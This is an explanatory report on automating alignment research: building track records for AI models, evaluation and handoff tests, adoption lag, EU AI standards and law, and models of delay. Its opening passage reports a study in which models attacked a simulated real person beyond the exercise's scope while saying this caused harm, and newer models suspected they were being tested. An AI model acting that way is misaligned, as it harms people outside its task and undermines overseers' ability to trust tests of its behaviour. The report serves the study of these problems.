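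In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and added more and more evidence that the target was a real person who had no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often when left to continue the task. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the person was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and behavior.

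A clean record of behavior can also be misleading. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 never did. But the reasons GPT-5.5 gave in its written reasoning for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of its task, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Newer Claude models did much better. Mythos 5.1 attempted the final step in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement this explains. The researchers also had to rely heavily on the models' own reasoning, which may not be accurate. Repeating these tests on the newer models wouldn't settle the question, because the models might again recognize them as tests.

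### When a new model replaces the old one

A company that has built a track record for one model will soon want to use the next. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that pace, at least five newer models would come out during a three-month study of one model. The company could keep using the model it studied, but it would give up whatever the newer ones do better.

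How much of the old record carries over depends on how sure the company is that the new model is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied this question for safety-critical software. If the old system's failure rate is p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new system's rate is no higher, then before any tests of the new system

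highest expected failure rate = 1 − c(1 − p)

With an old failure rate of 0.1%, the result is 1.1% at 99% confidence and 10.1% at 90% confidence. A small doubt about the new system outweighs an excellent record for the old one because the formula makes the worst-case assumption that the new system fails every time if it isn't as good as the old one.

Even a few tests can rule that out. By the same reasoning, if the new system passes 300 independent tests, the 10.1% falls to about 0.11%. So the old record can greatly reduce the testing needed, if the company has good grounds for its 90% confidence. For AI models those grounds are often weak, because a more capable model may have new ways to fail.

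Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's record as a starting estimate for a new system, even one that is certain to be more reliable. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an assessor thinks the old system was equally likely to be flawless or to fail 10% of the time. After 100 clean tests, the old system is almost certainly flawless. The new system is equally likely to be flawless or to fail 1% of the time, so it can't be worse. But 100 clean tests still leave a 27% chance that it has the flaw. Its expected failure rate is then 0.27%, about a thousand times higher than the old system's after the same tests.

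The same thing could happen with AI models. If each version fixes the obvious failures and leaves the rare ones, the models improve, but each clean test is weaker evidence that the remaining problems are gone.

### Faster ways to build a record

To avoid waiting for the value of new work to become clear, researchers can test AIs on questions whose answers the researchers already know but the AIs don't. Epoch AI has tested agents this way, as have Kirgis and colleagues. For the hardest kind of conceptual work, Redwood Research suggests using unpublished research from MIRI and from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could lead to extreme suffering. Researchers could also train a model only on texts from before a certain date and see whether it makes later discoveries. That would let them use decades of hindsight immediately, but the results would apply to a specially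 trained model, not the one the company wants to trust.

The supply of unpublished research is small, and an answer loses its value as a test once it gets into training data. Known answers can also be wrong, so an AI that found a better one might get a low score.

Forecasts of experimental results are far easier to collect. Before each experiment, the AI says how likely each outcome is, and its forecast can be graded against the result. The agents in Anthropic's August experiment tried 1,601 methods, so predicting each result beforehand would have added 1,601 graded forecasts with no extra training runs. If an AI's forecasts are well calibrated, about 400 of every 500 outcomes it gives an 80% chance should happen. However, an AI that forecasts results well may still misjudge which experiments matter.

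Redwood Research proposes a more demanding version. Developers would take an AI they had never trained to forecast and ask it to make the best forecasts it could with a huge amount of computing power. They would look at whether it made a serious effort, for example by training a copy of itself for the job. This would test whether the AI puts all its abilities into an unfamiliar task, and researchers could still check the forecasts.

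Researchers can measure how well an AI reviews other work by planting errors in it. If they hide 200 errors in a collection of papers and the AI finds 180, it catches about 90% of errors of that kind. They can then adjust for the ones it misses, which raises an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate to 0.11%. But people have to think of the errors, so a reviewer that finds every planted one might still miss mistakes that only an AI would make. Real mistakes that took people months to notice would make a better test, but collecting them takes time.

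A company can also extend trust one task at a time. It might first let AIs write code that has automatic tests, then run experiments, then choose which experiments to run. Redwood Research suggests that people could hand over strategic decisions last, once later AIs are good enough to make them. The AIs do useful work at each stage while building the track record for the next, so this needn't delay research much.

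However, the stages have to follow one another. Five stages of two months each would take ten months, which is more than the longest lead Greenblatt considers for a company acting alone. Shorter stages would leave less time for slow failures to appear. The most important decisions also come last, and the track record provides the least evidence about them.

### Tests for handoff

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sets a target for handoff: AIs that match the best human safety experts in research ability and judgment, and that try just as hard to make things go well. He discusses four main kinds of test.

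| Test | What the AIs do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar fields | make progress in a field that people already understand, such as string theory, without having seen the results | hard to set up, and less informative about strategic decisions |
| Work tests | do real safety research while people watch | people can't judge the hardest work |
| Exams | answer narrow questions or deal with unusual cases | may not show how good the AIs are at whole projects |
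| Staged temptations | get an easy chance to cheat | the AIs may realize that it is a test |

Redwood Research suggests using cheap tests for everyday development and saving the expensive ones for an occasional check, since repeated attempts weaken a test.

Developers could test whether good behavior extends to work that people can't check by training several versions of a model with different amounts of supervision, then examining each with the best methods available. If the less supervised versions behave much worse, good behavior probably depends on supervision that won't exist after handoff. If they behave about equally well, there is more reason to hope that good behavior will continue without it. Developers can train and compare the versions in parallel.

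Developers could also run a long trial. If the AIs would work alone for five months after handoff, developers could first give them a one-month project. At 50 times human speed, that is about four years of work, and developers would only have to assume that the AIs stay reliable for five times as long as the trial. Redwood Research thinks the trial's length is a smaller problem than evaluating the results. People might need many months, or even years, to judge several years' worth of conceptual work, even if faster AIs finished it sooner.

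Redwood Research expects testing automated researchers before trusting them to be "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months, because the testing depends on human judgment and AIs can't easily speed it up until people trust them. A few years would make it much easier. This is one of the clearest arguments for calendar time, and Redwood makes it while expecting AI labor to do most of the later work.

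### Whether trustworthy AIs would improve their successors

The first AIs to receive this trust may not need to be perfect. If they are well enough aligned, they will want to find and fix their own flaws and make their successors more trustworthy than themselves. Redwood Research calls this hope the "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside it. The AIs would also need the judgment to avoid terrible mistakes, such as building more capable successors before they know how to align them.

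Mistakes could instead build up as each generation of AI helps to assess the next. Bowkis and colleagues point out that assessing a new agent should also cover whether people will be able to check its research well enough to assess the agent after it. If each generation carries a 2% chance of a disastrous mistake, the total risk after ten generations is about 18%. If the risk starts at 2% and each generation halves it for the next, the total stays below 4%, however many generations follow.

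Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but is unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. The AIs might also misjudge how much effort their own alignment needs, since they would have the same trouble measuring it that people do.

There is little evidence yet that trustworthiness grows from one generation of models to the next. Claude Sonnet 5's results with Opus 4.8 show that one model can help align a more capable one when it has a score to aim for. To show that trustworthiness grows, researchers would need to follow several generations, each of which had a large part in aligning its successor, and running thousands of copies of one model can't replace that.

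### How long staged evidence takes in medicine

Drug developers already collect evidence in stages, testing a new drug on a few people before testing it on many, and regulators may require further studies after approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes one of these later studies, of an emergency painkiller. Its planners thought they could enroll 1,250 patients within two years. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. An AI company could run 1,250 short tasks in a day, so it could collect this kind of evidence much faster.

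That advantage shrinks when researchers have to wait for each result. The three fluoride varnish trials lasted between three and six years. The Boston trial ran from January 2011 to January 2017, although the researchers planned to treat and follow each child for only two years. With unlimited staff and volunteers, they could have enrolled every child on the first day and cut six years to about two. They couldn't have finished any sooner, because they were measuring how many children developed tooth decay over two years. Side effects were much quicker to study, since staff asked parents about them within days of each treatment.

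Drugs and varnishes also stay the same while researchers study them. If the varnish had changed every two weeks, it would have gone through about 50 versions before the Boston team finished following its first child. US regulators let manufacturers bring a new medical device to market faster by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold. Fluoride varnish reached the market this way, as a treatment for sensitive teeth. AI companies have no agreed way to show that two models are equivalent in this sense, so for now a company that wants to rely on a long record has to keep using the same model.

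## The delay between a research result and a change in practice

An alignment method makes AI safer only once developers use it. Adoption lag is the time between a research result and a change in what developers or regulators do. A result can pass through up to five stages: other researchers replicate it, a developer tries it on a production model (one it sells or plans to sell), the developer makes it part of regular training, a standards body writes it into an industry standard, and a legislature makes it a legal duty. Developers don't have to wait for a standard or a law, but some will act only when one requires it.

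### From a paper to a product

In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano and Jan Leike published a method for training AI systems on human preferences. People compared short clips of a system's behavior, and the system learned to do more of what they preferred. The team tested this on video games and simulated robots. The method reached the mass market about five years later in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

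*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the version that developers use for language models. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training teaches the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Reluctance to use a proven method doesn't seem to explain most of those five years. In 2017, no language model was good enough to become a popular assistant. OpenAI published a version of the method for instruction-following models in early 2022 and released ChatGPT less than a year later. AI labor could have completed many of the experiments in between much sooner, but it would still have needed better language models to apply the method to.

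### Replication and trials on production models

AI labor can probably shorten replication more than any other stage. Anthropic published the code and data from its April experiment, so anyone with enough chips could start checking the results immediately. If training runs were as short as those in the August experiment, 20 chips could repeat a method 20 times in about half an hour. But a failed replication by an AI may be weak evidence about the original result, since Epoch AI's agents had trouble rebuilding a method that was known to work.

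Only the developer can try a method on a model it keeps private. The main cause of delay in this case is doubt about whether the result transfers. The best method from April produced no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic says its agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they work with.

A method may also harm abilities that nobody tested, a possibility Chen and colleagues acknowledge for their own methods. A company that sells a coding assistant would want to check coding and whatever else its customers rely on. AI agents could run hundreds of these checks at once, but they couldn't tell whether a fix survives the later stages of training until those stages had finished.

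### Who decides to use it

Somebody then has to approve the change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that people still make the consequential decisions at leading AI companies, such as whether to start a costly training run or release a model. These people include chief executives, chief scientists and safety committee members.

Waiting for people already takes up much of the time in everyday work with AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude spends about 80% of its session time waiting for human input. If that were true of a whole project, an infinitely fast Claude would finish it only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the wait would make it five times as fast. The real difference is probably smaller, because one person can run several sessions at once and an idle session doesn't always delay the project.

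A full safety assessment can take much longer. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, a summary of talks at a research meeting, describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work. The analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report identified nine ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. AIs could gather and summarize much of this information, and a second report should be quicker. But six months is two-thirds of the longest lead Greenblatt considers for a company acting alone.

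Companies could also shorten the wait by letting AIs make the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do this. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If AIs also approved changes to training, the adoption lag could almost disappear, but people would lose a chance to stop a bad change before it took effect.

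### Cost and competition

A company may be convinced that a method works and still not use it because it costs too much. Suppose a new form of monitoring adds 20% to the cost of every answer. More evidence that the monitoring works won't lower that cost, and a company that adopts it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

One critic of the idea of "solving" alignment argues that a solution wouldn't work like a vaccine for all AI, because other companies and countries would keep building systems and each would have to choose to use it. A common reply is that researchers should look for methods that add nothing to the cost of building AI. Developers would have a reason to adopt such a method if it also made their products better. Training on human preferences fits this reply well, since it made language models easier to direct and more useful to customers.

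AI labor could help here by finding cheaper versions of costly methods. If agents cut the cost of the monitoring from 20% to 2%, most of the commercial objection would go away. They can't do the same for a measure that consists of waiting, such as holding back a model for six months to observe it in limited use. Competition therefore speeds up the adoption of safety methods that also improve the product and slows the adoption of those that make a company lose its lead.

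### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the gap between work produced and work put to use in software development, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

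| Measure | Level after adopting all three, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so one is a very poor replacement for the other. In the equal-weight formula that Forethought applied to AI research, an elasticity this low would limit the gain from unlimited AI output to 26% if human effort stayed the same. The 26% figure is only a rough illustration, because the study's model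 has several stages and AI agents help at more than one of them.

The gains shrank again when the software reached users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps grew in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any. The extra apps may not be very good, or people may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which.

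The comparison with alignment is loose. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which resembles an AI developer's changes to its training more closely than released software does. Counting releases may also understate progress, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to. An AI company could likewise put many alignment fixes into a single model, but it would have to test them together, since fixes that work alone might interfere with one another.

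### Agreeing on a standard

Standards can spread a method to companies that wouldn't have adopted it on their own, but many people have to agree on them first. In May 2023, the European Commission formally requested technical standards to support the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The JRC, the Commission's research service, explains that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time because it requires consensus among many groups, including small businesses and civil society.

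Two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request. By October 2025 some drafts were so late that CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public consultation, which stayed open to everyone, the members would skip the final vote, and comments from the consultation would be considered only for the next version.

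AI could have drafted those six documents in a day and sorted the comments as they came in, but it couldn't consent on behalf of the businesses and civic groups that would be affected by the result. The organizations saved time by asking for less agreement, a procedural choice that people can make with or without AI.

A published standard takes legal effect only after the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks that the standard matches the law. Once the standard is listed, authorities presume that companies following it comply with the legal requirements it covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first such listing, for a standard on quality management, on October 19, 2026. That was about 41 months after the original request.

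Faster procedures can also leave outsiders wanting more say or more information. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Turning a finding into law

The late standards also delayed the law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Companies were supposed to start meeting its requirements on August 2, 2026 for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The National Law Review reports that an amendment moved this date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the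 new date is August 2, 2028.

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies that would oversee and assess compliance. Both delays had made the law more burdensome for companies than expected. The standards were on the law's critical path, and the first standard gained legal recognition 11 weeks after the original deadline.

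Even postponing the deadline took eight months. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated November 19, 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on June 16, 2026. The Council, which represents the member governments, approved the amendment on June 29, and it appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

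The same amendment shows that lawmakers can act faster on a narrower question. It bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. Lawmakers added the ban to an existing list of prohibited practices and said that authorities should judge a provider's safeguards against the current state of the art, so enforcement doesn't have to wait for a committee to finish a standard.

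A law requiring companies to keep AI systems aligned would probably take longer to pass than that ban, because nobody has an agreed test for whether a company has complied. AIs could draft the legislation and help lawmakers understand the evidence. But lawmakers would still have to negotiate and vote, and an international agreement to slow AI development would need the consent of several governments.

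### Institutions or intelligence?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that institutions are the main limit on automated alignment research. It criticizes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automation, which holds that alignment research is limited mainly by how capable AIs are, and so will speed up as more capable AIs create greater risks. Some researchers and forecasters have therefore concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

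The position paper calls this a critical error. It argues that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does.

If this is right, a company can't wait for the critical period and then rely on AI labor to do everything. It might need experienced reviewers, chips set aside for safety work and an agreed procedure for acting on bad results. Putting these in place could take many months, but the company could start before the AIs that will do the research exist.

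The evidence from software and European law supports the argument about the later stages of adoption, when a good result exists and people have to act on it. The argument fits the research itself less well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote poor papers even though they didn't run out of resources. Better institutions might have caught the agents' mistakes sooner, but wouldn't have given them better judgment. AI capability still seems to be a serious limit on open-ended research.

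More capable AIs could also make institutions faster. An AI that explained a new method clearly and answered questions immediately might let a safety committee decide in a day instead of a month. This would help most when people are slow because they don't understand the evidence, and least when they understand it but want different things.

### How quickly one developer can act

A single developer can avoid many of these delays because it controls its own training and monitoring and can change both without waiting for a standard or a law. In 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced a fix for models that took harmful actions on their own initiative. In 2026, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its internal AI agents within months of an outside review.

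AI labor could shorten this delay further. The training data that Claude Sonnet 5 found for Opus 4.8 in under three days would add little time to a training run, so a company could use a fix like this in its next model without much delay.

This is a good reply to the claim that every alignment result must take years to affect practice, but it covers only changes that one company is able and willing to make by itself. If three companies can each build a dangerous system and only one adopts a new method, the other two are as dangerous as before. Publishing the method would let them use it, but it wouldn't give them a reason to accept its drawbacks. A finding that all three should slow down is even harder to act on, because any company that acts alone may fall behind.

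Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has changed anything. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies report voluntarily, irregularly and by their own measures how much work and decision-making they have handed to AIs. The researchers want a US government center to set a minimum standard for this reporting. Until that standard exists, a company might adopt a method within a week but need much longer to convince a regulator or a rival that it has.

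Quick adoption also leaves less time to discover that a method doesn't work. A company can usually undo a bad change to one model's training, though this takes some time and computing power. It may not be able to if it has already used that model to train successors or handed decisions over to it.

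## Whether delay and automated research substitute for or complement each other

If AI labor can do years of alignment research in months, a government might decide that it no longer needs to delay AI development. Or it might decide that delay is now more worthwhile, because each month produces far more research. Both conclusions rely on the idea of substitution, but in different senses.

In the first sense, one input substitutes for another if more of it lets people reach the same goal with less of the other. A farmer with more fertilizer can grow the same harvest on less land. In the second sense, two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes an extra unit of the other less valuable. By that test, fertilizer and land are usually complements, because an extra acre yields more when the farmer has fertilizer for it.

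AI labor could both substitute for delay and complement it. More labor could shorten the delay needed to reach a given safety goal and also increase the progress made in each extra month.

### A simple model of time and labor

Let T be the calendar time available, L the total research labor done in that time, and P the resulting progress, each relative to a starting level of 1:

P = (0.5T^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

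Forethought applied this formula to labor and computing power. Here, time replaces computing power and r replaces ρ. At r = 1, labor is a perfect substitute for time, and as r falls, it becomes a worse one.

The table shows results for r = −1. With 50 times the labor, progress rises from 1 to about 1.96, and no amount of labor can raise it above 2 without more time.

| | Original labor | 50 times the labor |
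|---|---|---|
| Original time | 1 | 1.96 |
| Twice the time | 1.33 | 3.85 |
| Gain from doubling the time | 0.33 | 1.89 |

Here, labor substitutes for time in the first sense, because a project with 50 times the labor makes the same progress in about half the time. But the two are complements in the second sense, because the extra labor makes doubling the time more than five times as valuable.

Other values of r give different results. The row for r = 0 shows the limit as r approaches zero.

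| r | Progress with 50 times the labor | Gain from doubling the time, original labor | Gain from doubling the time, 50 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 16.3 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 0.41 | 2.9 |
| −1 | 1.96 | 0.33 | 1.89 |

More labor makes extra time more valuable when r is below 1, and has no effect on the value of extra time when r = 1.

The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured r for alignment. It probably varies by problem. It could be close to 1 for failures where agents can test a new fix every hour and a half, and far below zero for a six-month study of how people supervise an agent.

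Progress also matters only if it is enough to make AI safe. Suppose r = −1 and safety requires progress of 1.2. With the original labor, the project fails in the original time but succeeds if the time is doubled. With 50 times the labor, it succeeds in the original time, so delay adds nothing, and labor and delay are substitutes in the second sense too. Now suppose safety requires progress of 3. Doubling the time is not enough with the original labor, but it makes the project succeed with 50 times as much, so labor and delay are complements. People who agree about how research works can therefore disagree about the value of delay if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

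*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the premise that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity will die or lose power unless developers hold back to give alignment research more time. This implies that AI labor alone would not solve alignment in those scenarios. Someone who expects AI labor to solve it easily will see little reason to wait.

The tables double the time but hold total labor fixed. A real delay usually adds labor too, because the researchers keep working. Even at r = 1, doubling the time raises progress by 25.5 with 50 times as many researchers, compared with 1 for the original staff. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on how many researchers are working during it.

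### What a month of lead buys

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calculated how much alignment research AIs could do in a month of lead time, once they are capable of it. He imagined a cautious group of developers that keeps pace with its rivals until going further would create a serious risk of AI takeover. The group then stops improving capabilities and uses its whole lead for alignment research, running copies of its latest model on the chips that trained it.

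Finnveden's inputs are now out of date. The model in his example had trained for a year on a quarter of the world's early-2023 capacity of GPUs and TPUs, the types of chip that run AI. Most of that capacity was on chips that would have struggled to run the best models of the time. He assumed that 100 tokens of the model's output would be worth one second of a human researcher's work, a figure he says he more or less made up.

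| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output of all copies together | estimate | 20 million tokens per second |
| Output worth one second of human research | assumption | 100 tokens, as ten parallel streams of ten |
| Speed of one stream | guess | 50 tokens per second |
| Research speed while running | 50 ÷ 10 | 5 times human speed |
| Speed including nights | 5 × 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 15 times human speed |

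Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would provide the work of 15,000 human researchers for 15 months. His inputs imply about 40,000 researchers, since each one uses ten streams, or 500 tokens per second, out of a total of 20 million tokens per second. He seems to have included the longer working day in the AIs' speed but left it out of their total output. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the 100 tokens.

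*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* explains that the more computing power an AI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run on the chips used to train it. Under the usual rule for efficient training, a developer with 1,000 times the computing power makes the model about 32 times larger and trains it on about 32 times as much data. Each copy then takes about 32 times as much computing power to run, but the developer has 1,000 times as many chips, so it can run about 32 times as many copies. If it also finishes training in four months instead of twelve, it needs three times as many chips, and can run nearly 100 times as many copies in total. Finnveden's staff of 15,000 would grow to about 1.5 million.

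Even with the original figure, the timing of a delay matters a lot. If 1,000 people worked on alignment, a month before automation would contain 1,000 researcher-months of labor, and a month afterward would contain 225,000. The second number isn't adjusted for duplicated work, which a parallelization exponent below 1 would account for.

At r = 1, the later month brings 113 times as much progress as the earlier one. At r = −1, it brings only about twice as much, because both months contain the same amount of calendar time. The argument for saving delay until after automation is therefore strongest if labor can easily replace time, but that is also when the research needs the least delay.

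Finnveden lists several ways the plan could fail. Human supervisors might be too few or too slow to direct so much research. A rival might steal the model, which would wipe out the lead at once. The developer might run out of money if it had to keep its best models off the market. How much work AIs can do safely depends on how well people have prepared, so he recommends doing a lot of alignment research in advance. He thinks a collective slowdown would be much safer than relying on one group's lead.

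### How long to wait before launching superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait before anyone launches superintelligence. He assumes that without it they would live another 40 years on average. He also assumes that if the launch goes well, new medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that if it goes badly, everyone will die. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the chance of disaster, but people die of other causes in the meantime.

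In the simplest version, the risk of disaster falls by the same percentage every year, and the best delay in years is

best delay = (1/s) × ln(p(m + s) / (m − n))

Here p is the risk of disaster from launching today, m is the current yearly death rate (1/40), and n is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the risk of disaster falls by a fraction g each year, then s = −ln(1 − g). If the result is zero or less, launching immediately is best. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50%.

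| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1 year | 0.5% |

Very slow progress favors a short delay because waiting achieves little. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting would lower it only from 50% to 49.5%. During that year, about 2.5% of people would die of other causes, and an immediate launch would have had an even chance of saving them. Very fast progress also favors a short delay because little risk remains after the first year or two. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it drops to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two. Progress favors the longest delay, about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

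A long delay can still be optimal when progress is slow. With an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives an optimal wait of 31.4 years. Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years for this case, an error that a reader pointed out in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Bostrom's results show how AI labor could lengthen or shorten the best delay, though he doesn't treat it as a separate input. At an initial risk of 50%, the best delay grows from zero to 9.4 years if AI labor raises safety progress from 1% to 10% a year, but shrinks from 9.4 to 1.7 years if it raises progress from 10% to 90% a year.

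The delay is shorter at the faster rate, but its first year is much more valuable. That year lowers the risk by 45 percentage points, compared with only five at the slower rate. The fifth year lowers it by more than three points at the slower rate but by less than a hundredth of a point at the faster one. Automated research could thus make a short delay far more valuable and a long one mostly unnecessary.

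### Before and after AGI

In Bostrom's fuller model, the pace of safety research can change. Phase 1 lasts until a developer has an AGI it could deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to progress quickly at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can finally study the real system and use it in their work, and then to slow as they run out of easier problems.

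The table shows one of his eight scenarios, with the risk at the end of each phase, assuming a starting risk of 50%.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| 2a: first work on the real system | 3.6 months | 70% | 27% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| 2d: fundamental research | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

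The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years and ends just as Phase 2b does. Those 1.3 years cut the risk by almost half, whereas the next five years would cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. This version of the model also gives less weight to later benefits and to each further year added to an already long life.

If the decision-maker could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best policy in Bostrom's model would be to skip Phase 1 entirely and still pause for 1.3 years.

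The recommended pause depends heavily on the assumed rates, which Bostrom chose for illustration. In one of his cases, AGI is available immediately and the risk is again 50%. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the risk falls by 5% a year in Phase 2c, and 4.1 years if it falls by 10% a year. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, or whether the early burst of progress will happen at all. Conceptual work might not speed up much just because researchers have a better model to examine.

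Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows the risk, but safety tests give some evidence about it. A test takes place each time research has cut the risk by another 20%, so faster research brings the tests forward. A developer can then launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. On average, testing lengthens the best delay in some scenarios and shortens it in others. In one, the delay falls from 6.3 years to 4.2, although the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. A government planning a delay might therefore do better to decide in advance which test results would end it than to set an end date.

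### Who counts in the calculation

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and his results depend heavily on how much longer a successful launch would let them live. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the risk of disaster is above 97%. If success gave people only 20 extra years, that threshold would be 33%.

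A serious objection is that human extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future people and giving little weight to what people today want. Many people alive today care about what happens after they die, and Haggstrom expects most would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

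The reader who caught the mistake in Bostrom's table also calculated how much concern for future generations would change the answer. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's simplest model is eight months, which gives people alive today a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

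In reply to critics, Bostrom said he considers this perspective only one part of a more complex moral view. He writes in his paper that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The objection weakens Bostrom's conclusion about slow progress much more than his conclusion about fast progress. When progress is slow, his model favors haste because people alive today would die while they waited. Someone who cared mainly about humanity's survival might gladly wait a century for progress of 1% a year to reduce a risk of 50% to 18%. When progress is fast, a short delay is enough on either view because the risk soon becomes very small.

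### Early or late delay

Finnveden and Bostrom both give reasons for delaying late, when AI labor is plentiful and researchers can study the system that worries them. But a company may have little time left by then. A rival that is six months behind at today's pace would catch up in about 18 days if automation made its capabilities research ten times as fast. At 15 times human speed, the leader's AIs could do about nine months of serial work in those 18 days. That is more than humans could have done in the original six months, but the company would have less than three weeks for training runs, human review and its own decisions.

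Commercial pressure against a pause may be strongest once AIs can do most research, because those AIs would be worth a great deal of money. A company that paused then would certainly lose money to avoid a disaster that might not happen. Automated research could also make a pause harder to enforce, because a small group with a good model could do work that once took a large laboratory. But public support for a pause could grow if AI starts taking people's jobs.

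Confidence in automated research might make people less willing to delay. The researcher David Africa expects racing between companies to intensify, encouraged by a belief that alignment problems will stay easy to find and fix, even late in development. If he is right, people may treat AI labor as a replacement for delay even when it makes delay more valuable.

The need for theoretical work is a separate reason to delay early. If Soares is right that alignment needs new concepts, and if AIs remain poor at conceptual work, the years before automation may be the only long period in which anyone can develop those concepts. A critic replying to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* notes that theoretical alignment has so far received almost no effort compared with the rest of AI. They argue that developers can always end a pause if researchers turn out to need more advanced systems.

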